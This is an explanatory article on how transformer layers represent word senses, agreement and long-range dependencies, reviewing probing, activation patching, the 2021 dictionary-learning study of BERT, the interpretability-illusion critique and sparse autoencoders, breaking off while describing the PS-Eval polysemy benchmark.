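# How transformer layers represent word senses, sentence patterns and long-range dependencies

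## Layers, hidden states and the three kinds of structure

A transformer is a neural network that revises a sequence of vectors in a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and hold one vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, for each token. At the bottom of the stack, this vector depends only on the token and its position. Higher up, it also depends on the surrounding text. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, have looked in these vectors for the meaning a word has in its sentence, the grammar of the sentence, and information from paragraphs earlier.

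### One token's path through the layers

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank". A reader knows from "pond" that "bank" here means the land beside the water. A transformer does not use this context at first. It looks up "bank" in an embedding matrix, a learned table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and combines that row with an encoding of the token's position. The row is the same for every "bank", so the occurrences in "central bank" and "river bank", a pair from *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025), start with the same vector and diverge only later.

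Older word-vector systems stopped at the table. On one mathematical account of them, a word's single vector is roughly an average of vectors for its separate senses, each weighted by how often that sense occurs in the training text:

$$v_{\text{bank}} \approx \sum_s p_s \, v_{\text{bank},s}$$

Here $p_s$ is the relative frequency of sense $s$. This average summarises the word across a whole corpus, so it doesn't indicate which sense the word has in a given sentence. The vector needs information from the neighbouring words to distinguish the senses, and the layers of a transformer can add it.

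A layer begins with attention. An attention head is a component that copies information to one position from others. From the vector at the current position it computes a query, and from the vector at each position it may draw on it computes a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length, gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

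$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j} \, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ from the layer below, $a_{i,j}$ is the weight, and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix that determines which part of $x_j$ the head passes on. If "pond" gets a large weight at the position of "bank", some of what the vector for "pond" holds ends up in the vector for "bank". Several heads work side by side, eight per layer in the original transformer of 2017. Each has its own matrices, so different heads can pick out different relations between words.

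A feed-forward step follows attention. It applies two more learned matrices, with a simple non-linear function between them, to each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention.

Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l, \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

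Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value after a given layer the token's hidden state at that layer. The next layer takes the hidden state as input and repeats the process. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's predictions come from these scores. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside each layer, so the plain sum is an approximation, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes.

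Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, finding information at a layer doesn't show that the layer computed it. The hidden state at layer 8 is the sum of the input vector and the outputs of all eight layers. If a researcher finds the sense of a word there, layer 8 may have computed it, or layer 2 may have added it and the later layers left it unchanged.

### Why a decoder cannot use a later clue

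The sum in the formula for an attention head runs over $j \le i$, so it includes only the current token and those before it. A model with this limit is a decoder. GPT-2, the Llama models and most of the systems behind current chatbots are decoders. They have this limit because developers train them to predict each next token. A model learning to predict "apple" after "The boy ate the", an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), must not have "apple" among its inputs. A mask therefore sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

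An encoder has no such mask. Google trained BERT, an encoder it released in 2018, to fill in hidden words in a text using the context on both sides of each blank.

A reader can tell from the whole sentence that "left" is a verb in "The two left early" and means a side in "The two left shoes did not match". In an encoder the hidden state at "left" can differ between the sentences, because "early" and "shoes" can both feed into it. In a decoder the state at "left" depends only on "The two left", so it is the same vector in both sentences at every layer, however large the model. The state at "shoes" can encode that "left" meant a side, but the state at "left" doesn't change. Jurafsky and Martin make a similar point with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", which can continue with "was too tired" or "was too wide". At "it" a decoder has no evidence for whether the word refers to the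 chicken or the road, and they suggest that its state might include information about both.

When designing an experiment, it is easy to forget that a decoder's state at a word cannot depend on later words. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied three decoders in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. For one test, they give the example pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The clue comes after "bank" in both sentences, so a decoder's states at that word are identical and exchanging them would change nothing. A usable pair would have the clue before the ambiguous word.

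Writing the text out twice gets around the mask, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) reports a test on sentences that begin alike and end differently. When each sentence appears only once, the states for the shared beginning are identical because the mask hides the endings. In the second copy, those states differed between the sentences, so they must have contained information from the endings in the first copy.

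Much of what researchers know about grammar in transformers comes from encoders. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles that had appeared by July 2025. Of these, 59 percent cover only models that use context on both sides, 28 percent cover only decoders, and 13 percent cover both. BERT alone accounts for 30 percent of the results collected in the review.

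### Three examples

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sorts its findings in BERT into word senses, sentence-level patterns and long-range dependencies. This division is convenient for the field as a whole, and one example of each is enough for most of what follows.

The example for word senses is "left", which can mean "departed" or the opposite of "right". These meanings have separate origins, which makes "left" a homonym, a word form with unrelated meanings. A polyseme has related meanings, and Scott and colleagues give the example of "mouse", the animal and the computer device. "Left" also has related meanings, since its uses in "she left" and "there is no milk left" both come from the verb "leave". Some papers on language models use "polysemy" for any word with more than one meaning. "Left" meaning "departed" is a verb, while the opposite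 of "right" is usually an adjective or a noun, so a model could separate the two by part of speech without representing anything finer about their meaning.

The example for sentence grammar is "The keys to the old cabinet are", adapted from a sentence in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). English present-tense verbs agree with their subject in number, so "keys" takes "are". Four words separate the two, and the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. An intervening noun that differs in number from the subject is called an attractor, because a speaker or model that goes by the most recent noun will produce "is".

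A dependency tree shows why "is" would be wrong. Every word in the tree except one attaches to another word, its head. "Keys" attaches directly to the verb as its subject. "Cabinet" is part of the phrase that describes the keys, so it is below "keys" in the tree, and "old" is below "cabinet". Although "cabinet" is next to the verb in the sentence, "keys" is fewer steps from the verb in the tree. Agreement follows the tree, so linguists have long treated it as evidence that speakers represent sentences as more than strings of words.

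Linzen and colleagues showed why attractors matter for test design using the LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They trained it to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural, and it erred in only 0.83 percent of cases. A second network, given only the common nouns in order, erred in 4.2 percent, which suggests that the task requires almost no grammar for most everyday sentences. The first network's error rate rose to between 5 and 7 percent when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, and to 17.6 percent with four attractors. The LSTM has been superseded, but for transformers too, a high score on agreement is informative only if the test sentences contain attractors.

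Another link of this kind is the filler-gap dependency. An English object normally follows its verb, as in "She bought a lamp", but in "What did she buy" the object, "what", comes at the front. The word "what" is called the filler, and the empty position after "buy" is the gap. More words can come between them, as in "What did the man in the blue coat say she bought". A model has to predict that a word will be missing, whereas agreement requires it to predict the right form of a word.

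The last example needs a longer text. Suppose a news report mentions "the Harlow Street footbridge" in its first paragraph, moves on to the council's budget, and five paragraphs later contains the words "the Harlow Street". A reader expects "footbridge" to come next because the first paragraph mentioned it. The grammar of the later sentence and a general knowledge of English would not be enough to predict it.

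### Two meanings of "long-range"

Researchers call both the keys and the footbridge examples long-range or long-distance dependencies, but the two have little else in common. The link between "keys" and "are" is grammatical and stays inside one sentence. Linzen and colleagues used only sentences of fewer than 50 words, and in their analysis of distance the subject and verb were almost always at most about 15 words apart. The link between the two mentions of the footbridge crosses sentence boundaries and can span hundreds or thousands of tokens.

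The two kinds of link also require different things of the model. For agreement, it needs one piece of information, singular or plural, and the hard part is taking it from the right noun. For the footbridge, it needs a specific word, and the hard part is finding where in the text that word appears. A model whose attention reached back only 50 words could in principle get every sentence in Linzen and colleagues' test right, but it would have no access to the first mention of the bridge. A program that looked for the last occurrence of "Harlow Street" and copied whatever came next would complete the news report correctly, but it couldn't choose the verb in the sentence about the keys. A result on one kind of link is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the other.

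However, distance alone does not distinguish the two cases. Linzen and colleagues point out that a sentence with "Paris" in it is more likely to contain "France", no matter how many words are between them, and a model can learn this while treating the sentence as an unordered list of words. Such an association may span a long stretch of text without involving a tree or the retrieval of an earlier passage, so studies that report a benefit from distant context have to rule it out as the cause.

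### Present, readable, used

Saying that a model "represents" the sense of a word or the number of a subject can mean three different things. For example, in "The keys to the old cabinet are", one claim is that the hidden state at "cabinet" contains information about the plural subject, so it differs systematically from the state after "The key to the old cabinet". Another is that a given method can read this information. The strongest claim is that the model uses the information to predict "are".

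Different evidence bears on each:

- Presence: any method that recovers the property from new examples, better than chance and without help from a confound, shows that the information is there; a method that fails shows little, because another might succeed.
- Readability: the accuracy of one particular method, set against suitable controls, shows how easily that method gets at the information.
- Use: a change to the hidden state, followed by a change in the model's output, shows that the output depends on what the researcher altered.

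The usual tool for reading hidden states is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a labelled property such as "plural subject". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes how hard it is to separate even the first two claims. Some researchers want the most powerful probe because they think it gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds. But a powerful probe can also memorise its training examples, and then its accuracy reflects the probe rather than the language model. One check is to train the probe on random labels for the same words. If it learns those nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is little evidence about the language model.

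Probing measures whether information is available but not whether it has any causal role, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) also stresses. Belinkov reviews work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties such as part of speech from hidden states until a linear probe could no longer find them. Removing a property that a probe had detected accurately did not always make the model's predictions much worse. An earlier study by Giulianelli and colleagues was more favourable to probes. They used a probe for subject number to adjust a language model's states, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test agreement. Probes therefore sometimes find information the model relies on and sometimes do not, and a probe's accuracy alone does not show which is the case.

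A model can also use a difference between hidden states that a similarity measure partly misses. Scott and colleagues measured the angle between an ambiguous word's hidden states in two contexts. The angle shrank in late layers, yet swapping the states still changed the model's predictions almost completely.

To test whether the model uses information in a hidden state to choose between "is" and "are", a researcher could run it on "The key to the old cabinet", store the hidden state at "cabinet", and insert it at the same place while the model processes "The keys to the old cabinet". This is called activation patching. If "is" becomes more likely than "are", something in the inserted vector affects the choice. Replacing the whole vector does not show which part of it had the effect, so finer interventions change a single direction or component. Ablation removes a component or sets it to zero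 to show what the model loses without it.

Behavioural tests, which examine only a model's output, provide the simplest evidence. On a common benchmark of paired sentences, Graichen and colleagues report median accuracies above 85 percent for every category of agreement. Information about agreement must therefore reach the output, but these scores do not show which hidden states carry it. Interventions can show this, though only 19 percent of the studies in the review use them.

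## The dictionary-learning study of BERT that named the three levels

A probe can only test for a property that a researcher has already thought of and labelled. Yun and colleagues wanted a method that could also find patterns nobody had listed in advance, and they found one in earlier work on word vectors. They presented the results in June 2021 at a workshop on extracting knowledge from neural networks. They identified their three levels (word senses, sentence-level patterns and long-range dependencies) by reading the method's output, so the evidence for the levels depends on how reliable both the method and their reading are.

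### From one vector per word to one per occurrence

Arora and colleagues in 2018 and Zhang and colleagues in 2019 worked out how to take apart the single vector that older systems gave each word. Yun and colleagues give the example of "apple":

$$\text{apple} = 0.09\,\text{dessert} + 0.11\,\text{organism} + 0.16\,\text{fruit} + 0.22\,\text{mobile\&IT} + 0.42\,\text{other}$$

Each name on the right stands for a vector that many words share. "Dessert" also goes into the vectors for other sweet foods, and "mobile&IT" is in the sum because of the company Apple. "Other" has the largest weight, and the named meanings account for only a little more than half of the total.

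In a static vector these weights never change. Yun and colleagues proposed that a transformer's hidden states are sums of the same kind, with weights that depend on the context. In a recipe, the state for "apple" would then have a large dessert component and little or nothing from mobile phones. They call the shared vectors transformer factors, and they write a hidden state $x$ as

$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha \ge 0$$

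The matrix $\Phi$ is the dictionary, and each of its $m$ columns is one factor. The vector $\alpha$ contains an activation for each factor, which is the amount of that factor in $x$. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the small part of $x$ that the factors do not account for. Most activations should be zero, and none can be negative, so a state that lacks a property has none of the corresponding factor, and two opposite properties need two factors.

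With more factors than dimensions, there are many ways to write the same state, and the method has to choose among them. Suppose that hidden states had two numbers and the dictionary had three factors, $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (0.6, 0.8)$. The state $x = (1.2, 1.6)$ equals $1.2A + 1.6B$, but it also equals $2C$. Sparse coding, the procedure for finding $\alpha$, prefers the second because it charges for the total activation:

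$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \Phi\alpha \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \alpha_c$$

The activations add up to 2.8 in the first version and to 2 in the second. Yun and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.27 after trying values from 0.03 to 3. At 0.27, the best code for this state shrinks from $2C$ to $1.73C$, and this reconstructs $x$ as about $(1.04, 1.38)$. The reconstruction error rises slightly, but the penalty falls by more. The penalty therefore makes all activations somewhat too small, and it can remove a weak trace of a property altogether.

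### Learning the factors

The factors were known in the example, but in BERT the procedure has to find both the factors and the activations, so it alternates between them. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the activations for a batch of 200 hidden states, using an iterative algorithm called FISTA. It then holds the activations fixed and adjusts the dictionary by one small step to reduce the reconstruction error. Yun and colleagues repeated this 200,000 times, which took about two days on one graphics card. They ran FISTA for 1,000 steps on each batch, although fewer than 300 were usually enough. Sparse autoencoders, the successors of this method, replace FISTA with a small neural network that computes the activations in one pass.

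During training, no factor may be longer than 1. Without this limit, the procedure could double every factor and halve every activation, which would lower the penalty without making the codes any sparser. The procedure also weights each state in proportion to the inverse square root of its word's frequency. Otherwise, frequent words such as "the" and "a" would take up much of the dictionary.

The study used the 12-layer version of BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, and one dictionary for all layers. The layers share a dictionary because whatever an early layer wrote to the residual stream should still be in the sum later on. Sharing also lets a researcher follow one factor up through the model. If each layer had its own dictionary, factor 30 at layer 4 might have no counterpart at layer 8. The blogger credwood, who adapted the study's code, reports in *Sparse Dictionary Learning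 and Transformer Interpretability* that in practice the code takes hidden states from every other layer. The texts are extracts cut by length, so they often start or stop in the middle of a sentence.

Yun and colleagues say only that the number of factors, $m$, is typically larger than the number of dimensions. The factors they print are numbered as high as 386, but without knowing $m$, readers can't work out what share of the dictionary these examples represent. In the published version, they acknowledge a risk of cherry-picking, and they built a website where readers can browse more factors.

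### Three ways to read a factor

The procedure produces factors without names. To name one, Yun and colleagues collected the 1,000 hidden states where it was most active at a given layer, each from a different text, and looked for something the words or their contexts had in common. They had first tried this on each of the 768 numbers in the hidden state and found no meaning in them.

The importance score shows where in the model a factor is strong. For factor $c$ at layer $l$, it is the average of the 1,000 largest activations:

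$$I_c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } 1000} \alpha_c^{(l)}(x)$$

The scores of some factors peak in the early layers and then slowly decline, while others rise gradually and peak late. Yun and colleagues treated an early peak as a sign of low-level information, and found that such factors usually stood for one meaning of a word. Factors that peaked after layer 6 mostly stood for something larger than a word meaning. Scores for the 768 individual numbers in BERT's hidden vectors showed no such pattern.

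Yun and colleagues take the smooth curves as a sign that BERT keeps early features and builds abstract ones step by step. Some smoothness would appear anyway, because each hidden state contains the one below it. The score measures only how strong a factor is in its top 1,000 cases, not how often it is active, and a layer with longer vectors will tend to get higher scores for every factor.

A third tool, LIME, estimates which words in the surrounding text are responsible for a high activation. Ribeiro and colleagues published it in 2016 as a way to explain the output of any classifier. Starting from a text with a high activation at some word, it works as follows:

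1. Make many copies of the text, and in each one replace a random selection of tokens with BERT's marker for an unknown word.
2. Run BERT on every copy and compute the activation of the factor at the same position.
3. Describe each copy by a list $z$, with a 1 for every token that is still there and a 0 for every token that is masked.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the activation from $z$.

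The last step uses ridge regression, which keeps the weights small:

$$\min_w \sum_n \omega_n \Big( f_n - \sum_t w_t z_{n,t} \Big)^2 + \sigma \sum_t w_t^2$$

Here $f_n$ is the activation in copy $n$, and $\omega_n$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The weight $w_t$ is the estimated contribution of token $t$. Yun and colleagues ran the regression, then repeated it with only the tokens that had the largest weights. Colouring the tokens by weight turns the text into a saliency map. A negative weight means the activation rises when the token is gone, and they admit that such weights are hard to interpret.

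LIME changes the input and measures how a factor's activation changes, so it gives causal evidence about what activates the factor. Because Yun and colleagues never added or removed a factor inside the running model to see whether the model's predictions changed, their results don't show whether BERT uses the information the factor represents.

### Word senses and the verb "left"

The study tests factor 30 more thoroughly than any other factor. At layer 0, its top examples use the word "left" in any sense, as in a man who "left his family", a left hand, the left wing of a party and a left halfback. At layer 2, most of them use it as a verb. By layer 4, Yun and colleagues found only "left" in the sense of leaving or exiting.

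They checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts in which people have labelled every word's part of speech. They compared sentences that use "left" as a verb with all other sentences containing "left". At layer 0, the average activation of factor 30 was the same in both groups. At layer 2 it was higher for the verb, and at layer 4 the groups hardly overlapped. Layer 0 is presumably the input to the first layer. If so, the averages there had to match, because every "left" starts from the same row of the embedding matrix.

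Yun and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, that had to decide from the activation of factor 30 at layer 4 alone whether "left" was a verb. They compared it with two part-of-speech taggers:

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tagger (averaged perceptron) | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| BERT fine-tuned for tagging | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
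| Factor 30 at layer 4 | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |

Precision is the share of words labeled as verbs that are verbs, recall is the share of verbs that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. The factor separates the groups impressively well for something learned without labels. Yun and colleagues conclude that it does better than two supervised classifiers, but its advantage over fine-tuned BERT is 0.2 points, with no margin of error given. The comparison is also uneven, because the taggers learned to label every word in the language, while the logistic regression learned only from labels for "left". Its input was a factor that the researchers had picked because its top examples looked like the verb. The results suggest that one direction at layer 4 holds nearly all the information needed to decide whether "left" is a verb.

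The decision is also about part of speech. "Left" as a verb has several meanings, and factor 30 doesn't separate them. The top examples at layer 4 in the appendix are labeled "leaving, exiting", but they include uses in which nobody departs, such as a man who left everything to his son in his will, a story that its creator had left unfinished, and a government that had left thousands unemployed. To show that the factor represents a sense, the test would have to separate these uses from "the mob eventually left", which the Brown corpus labels cannot do.

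Other low-level factors are less tidy. Factor 2 represents "mind" as the thing one thinks with, and all its top examples fit except one, which has "head" instead. Yun and colleagues describe factor 16 as "park" used as a personal name. That fits a defendant called Park, and perhaps the band Linkin Park, but the top examples also include theme park guests and the Central Park zoo. Factor 33 is supposed to represent the noun "light", but its examples include a light-brown Volkswagen. In an early version of the paper, Yun and colleagues wrote that all the top words they showed had a single sense. In the published version, they changed this to nearly all and named the Volkswagen as an exception. Factor 47 represents "tree", "trees", "plant" and "plants", so a low-level factor need not belong to a single word.

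### Sentence patterns, from adjectives to unit conversions

For the middle level, Yun and colleagues took ten factors and counted how many of the top 200 examples at each of four layers matched the pattern they had named. Sorted by the result at layer 4, the percentages are:

| Factor | Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | unit conversion in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
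| 86 | sports season written as two years | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| 184 | institution followed by its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| 195 | list of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 125 | person introduced by career and name | 15.5 | 99.0 | 100 | 98.5 |
| 225 | US place written as city and state | 51.5 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 77.5 |
| 50 | doing or making something again | 74.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
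| 42 | something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 193 | span of years | 97.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 95.5 |
| 102 | African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Factor 13 is the clearest case of a pattern that develops across layers. At layer 10, its examples are unit conversions such as "4 m (13 ft)". The top examples at layers 4 and 6 instead have parentheses containing an actor's name after a film role, or a journal's issue number. Yun and colleagues conclude that BERT builds the pattern from parts, representing parentheses and numbers first and combining them in later layers. A linguist would be unlikely to write a probe for unit conversions, so dictionary learning can find patterns like this that probing would probably miss.

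In the bottom rows, by contrast, the factors for misfortune, spans of years and African names already match their descriptions in at least 94 percent of top examples at layer 4, the same layer at which "left" becomes separable. African names and misfortunes also depend more on vocabulary than on sentence structure. The middle level therefore contains both patterns that need several words in a certain order and groups of words with a similar topic. All ten rows measure how many top examples fit the description, not how many instances of the pattern activate the factor. Factor 13's 95.5 percent would stay the same even if the factor failed to activate on thousands of unit conversions.

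Yun and colleagues went further with factor 35, which they describe as a run of consecutive adjectives. One of its top examples is from a review that calls an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs". They edited this sentence in several ways and measured the activation at one word in each version, at layer 8:

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 |
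| Different positive adjectives ("delightful", "lively") | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives ("heartbroken", "boring") | 8.2 |
| New sentence, a book described as "innovative, beautiful and brilliant" | 7.9 |
| Three of the first four adjectives deleted | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives ("natural", "smooth", "rock", "electronic") | 6.2 |
| Three of the first four adjectives replaced by the unknown-word marker | 5.3 |
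| Unrelated sentence about a game with balloons | 0.0 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that the closer a sentence is to the pattern, the higher the activation. The first rows support this, since the factor stays strong when every adjective changes, so it doesn't depend on particular words. The deletion fits their description less well, because it leaves a much shorter run of adjectives, yet the activation is higher than with four neutral ones. "Rock" is usually a noun, which may explain part of the difference. Another possible explanation is that the factor responds to opinions as well as to grammar. Its top examples at layers 4, 6 and 8 nearly all come from reviews of films, games and music, and the new sentence about the book is also praise. Testing a phrase like "a small round wooden table" would have helped to separate the two explanations, but they did not try one.

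### Repetition and biographies at the highest level

The third level has no score of its own. The importance curves of sentence-level and long-range factors both rise slowly and peak late, so Yun and colleagues sorted these factors by hand, with LIME as an aid. The scores support a difference between early and late factors, but they don't place long-range factors deeper than sentence patterns, so they don't show that BERT handles words first, then sentences, then longer stretches of text. Credwood suggests learning separate dictionaries for the state halfway through each layer, after attention and before the feed-forward step, because attention heads are likely to matter for both kinds of factor.

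Factor 297 responds to repetition. One of its top examples at layer 10 mentions the song "Can't Get You Out of My Head" twice, and another repeats a phrase about airline passengers and Star Alliance three times. A third is a bibliography that repeats the title of a music book series in every entry. The repeated words are unrelated from one text to the next. Yun and colleagues suggest that BERT detects when two vectors are nearly identical, whatever they represent. They did not look for a mechanism, but one candidate is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current words.

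Factor 322 corresponds to the beginning of a biography. In its top examples, the saliency map gives high weights to the person's name, date of birth, family relations and career. Yun and colleagues regard each of these as mid-level information that the factor combines. A typical example opens a section on director Stanley Kubrick's early life with his date and place of birth, followed by his parents.

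The saliency maps are better evidence for the biography pattern than for the repetition pattern. LIME treats the activation as a sum of separate contributions from single tokens, and a name, a date and a profession could well contribute separately. But a repetition requires both copies, and if the factor activates only when both mentions of the song title are present, the regression will still give each mention a positive weight, as it would if either one were enough. A more direct test would replace only the first mention with a different title of the same length and see whether the activation at the second mention falls to zero.

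"Long-range" also covers only modest distances here. The printed extracts are roughly 100 words long, and in many of the biographies the name, dates and profession are next to each other in one sentence. These distances are longer than those between most subjects and their verbs, but much shorter than the five paragraphs between the two mentions of the footbridge in the previous section. The appendix lists two more high-level factors, for texts about war and texts about music production. A model could recognise either topic from an unordered list of the words in the extract, so neither factor is evidence that BERT relates distant passages to each other.

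### Top examples from one kind of text

Almost all the names in this study come from reading top examples, a practice that another team cast doubt on in the same year. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They ran each sentence through BERT and represented it by the final hidden state of the special token at the start of every BERT input. Then they read the sentences that produced the highest values for single neurons, meaning single numbers out of the 768 in that hidden state.

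The top sentences for neuron 221 follow a clear pattern in each set, but none of the patterns holds in the other sets. In the Quora set, the sentences all ask about the meaning of a song, which looks like a convincing interpretation on its own. In the first Wikipedia set, they open with a date and report a historical event. In the novels, a character takes an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

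To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators groups of ten sentences without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or randomly selected. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the groups from neurons, 82 percent of the groups from randomly chosen directions, and 14 percent of the groups of random sentences. So a randomly chosen direction looked as meaningful as a neuron. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

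They trace the illusion to three causes. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy, so the most extreme sentences in any direction will differ from source to source. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within a region, so the top ten in any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the topic does not grow stronger along that direction. The 1 percent of Quora sentences furthest from the rest also account for 48 percent of all top places, although the illusion persisted without them. Third, the annotators varied a great deal in how many patterns they reported. One found 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another found 40 patterns in 25.

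Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence that some directions are real. For each neuron, they checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value increased. This held in all four sources for 1.9 percent of neuron-word pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce. They argue that ten top sentences from one source are a poor way to find such directions.

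The objection applies less directly to transformer factors. Yun and colleagues studied the states of individual words, which Bolukbasi and colleagues list as still to be tested. Training also selects the factors for their ability to reconstruct hidden states from a few parts, so they are neither single neurons nor random directions. The percentages for the middle level are based on 200 examples each, not ten. However, Yun and colleagues report no blind annotation and no comparison with random directions, and their printed examples all look like encyclopedia text. Some of their labels are the kind the illusion would produce. They describe factor 99 as "past tense", but its top examples are almost all sentences in which a magazine, a critic or a record company ranked, described or released something. They label factor 24 as male names, but its examples include a mushroom and a dinosaur.

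The edited sentences for factor 35 partly address the objection because they test a prediction that could fail, whereas a description of the top examples can be fitted to them afterwards. The activation stayed high with new adjectives and in a newly written sentence, so the pattern isn't an accident of one group of neighbouring texts. But there are only eight sentences for one factor, and all except the unrelated one are reviews. They don't show what factor 35 responds to in a novel or a legal document, which is the case that worries Bolukbasi and colleagues.

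The test of "left" answers them better, although Yun and colleagues did not design it for this purpose. Factor 30 also separated the verb from the other uses in the Brown corpus, a separate collection that other people had labeled. But the test covers only sentences that contain "left", so it doesn't rule out that the factor responds to other words in other kinds of text. A similar check would be easy to run for factor 99. If that factor stands for the past tense, it should be active at "pulled" in a novel's "Lara pulled out the document" as well as at "ranked" in an article about a magazine's list of songs.

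## Sparse autoencoders on later language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small trained network to compute activations, instead of the slow search used in the 2021 BERT study. This makes dictionary learning fast enough to use on much larger models. Researchers have since applied SAEs to GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and open models such as Gemma and Llama.

### A trained encoder in place of a search

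An SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations $f(x)$ from a hidden state $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from the activations:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This kind of decoder is little more than a matrix and has nothing to do with decoder models such as GPT-2. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the matrix is the dictionary. The two vectors $b$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a simple function that turns most activations into zeros. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

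$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total activation, as in sparse coding. The expansion ratio is the number of features divided by the number of dimensions in the hidden state. GPT-2 small's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so a ratio of 32 gives 24,576 features.

The drawback of the single pass is that an encoder computes each score without regard to the others, whereas FISTA weighs the features against each other for every state. Take the three factors from the previous section, $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (0, 1)$ and $C = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the state $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, which equals $2C$. An encoder that takes the dot product of $x$ with each factor gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The standard choice for $\sigma$, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so all three factors would stay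 active and the reconstruction would be $(2.4, 3.2)$, twice the correct value. Offsets of −1.6 would switch off $A$ and $B$, but they would also cut $C$ from 2.0 to 0.4. A trained encoder finds better weights than these, but suppressing weak activations still tends to shrink strong ones.

TopK and JumpReLU both avoid this problem. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty term. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. In the example, TopK with $k = 1$ and JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 both leave $C$ at 2.0 and reconstruct the state exactly. Public collections of SAEs use both methods. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, while the public SAEs that the paper uses for Qwen and Llama are TopK.

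Tens of thousands of features have too many top examples for people to read, so researchers often have a language model explain each feature. They then score each explanation by how well it predicts where the feature activates. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study, checked how much these scores depend on top examples. The scores were significantly lower on randomly selected text fragments, but the learned features still outscored the alternatives, especially in early layers.

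### Does each sense have its own feature?

A low reconstruction error with few active features doesn't guarantee that any feature stands for a single meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, built PS-Eval to test this directly. They drew it from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word, labelled by whether the word means the same thing in both. They kept only pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer decoder they mostly studied. This left 1,112 pairs, half with the same meaning and half with different ones.

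One pair with different meanings contrasts "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" with "The space between his teeth". A pair with the same meaning sets the teeth beside "They stopped at an open space in the jungle". Minegishi and colleagues put each sentence into a fixed template containing the target word, run the SAE on the model's activation at that word, and note which feature is most active. If the top feature is the same for both sentences, the prediction is "same meaning":

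| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | true positive | false positive |
| Different top feature | false negative | true negative |

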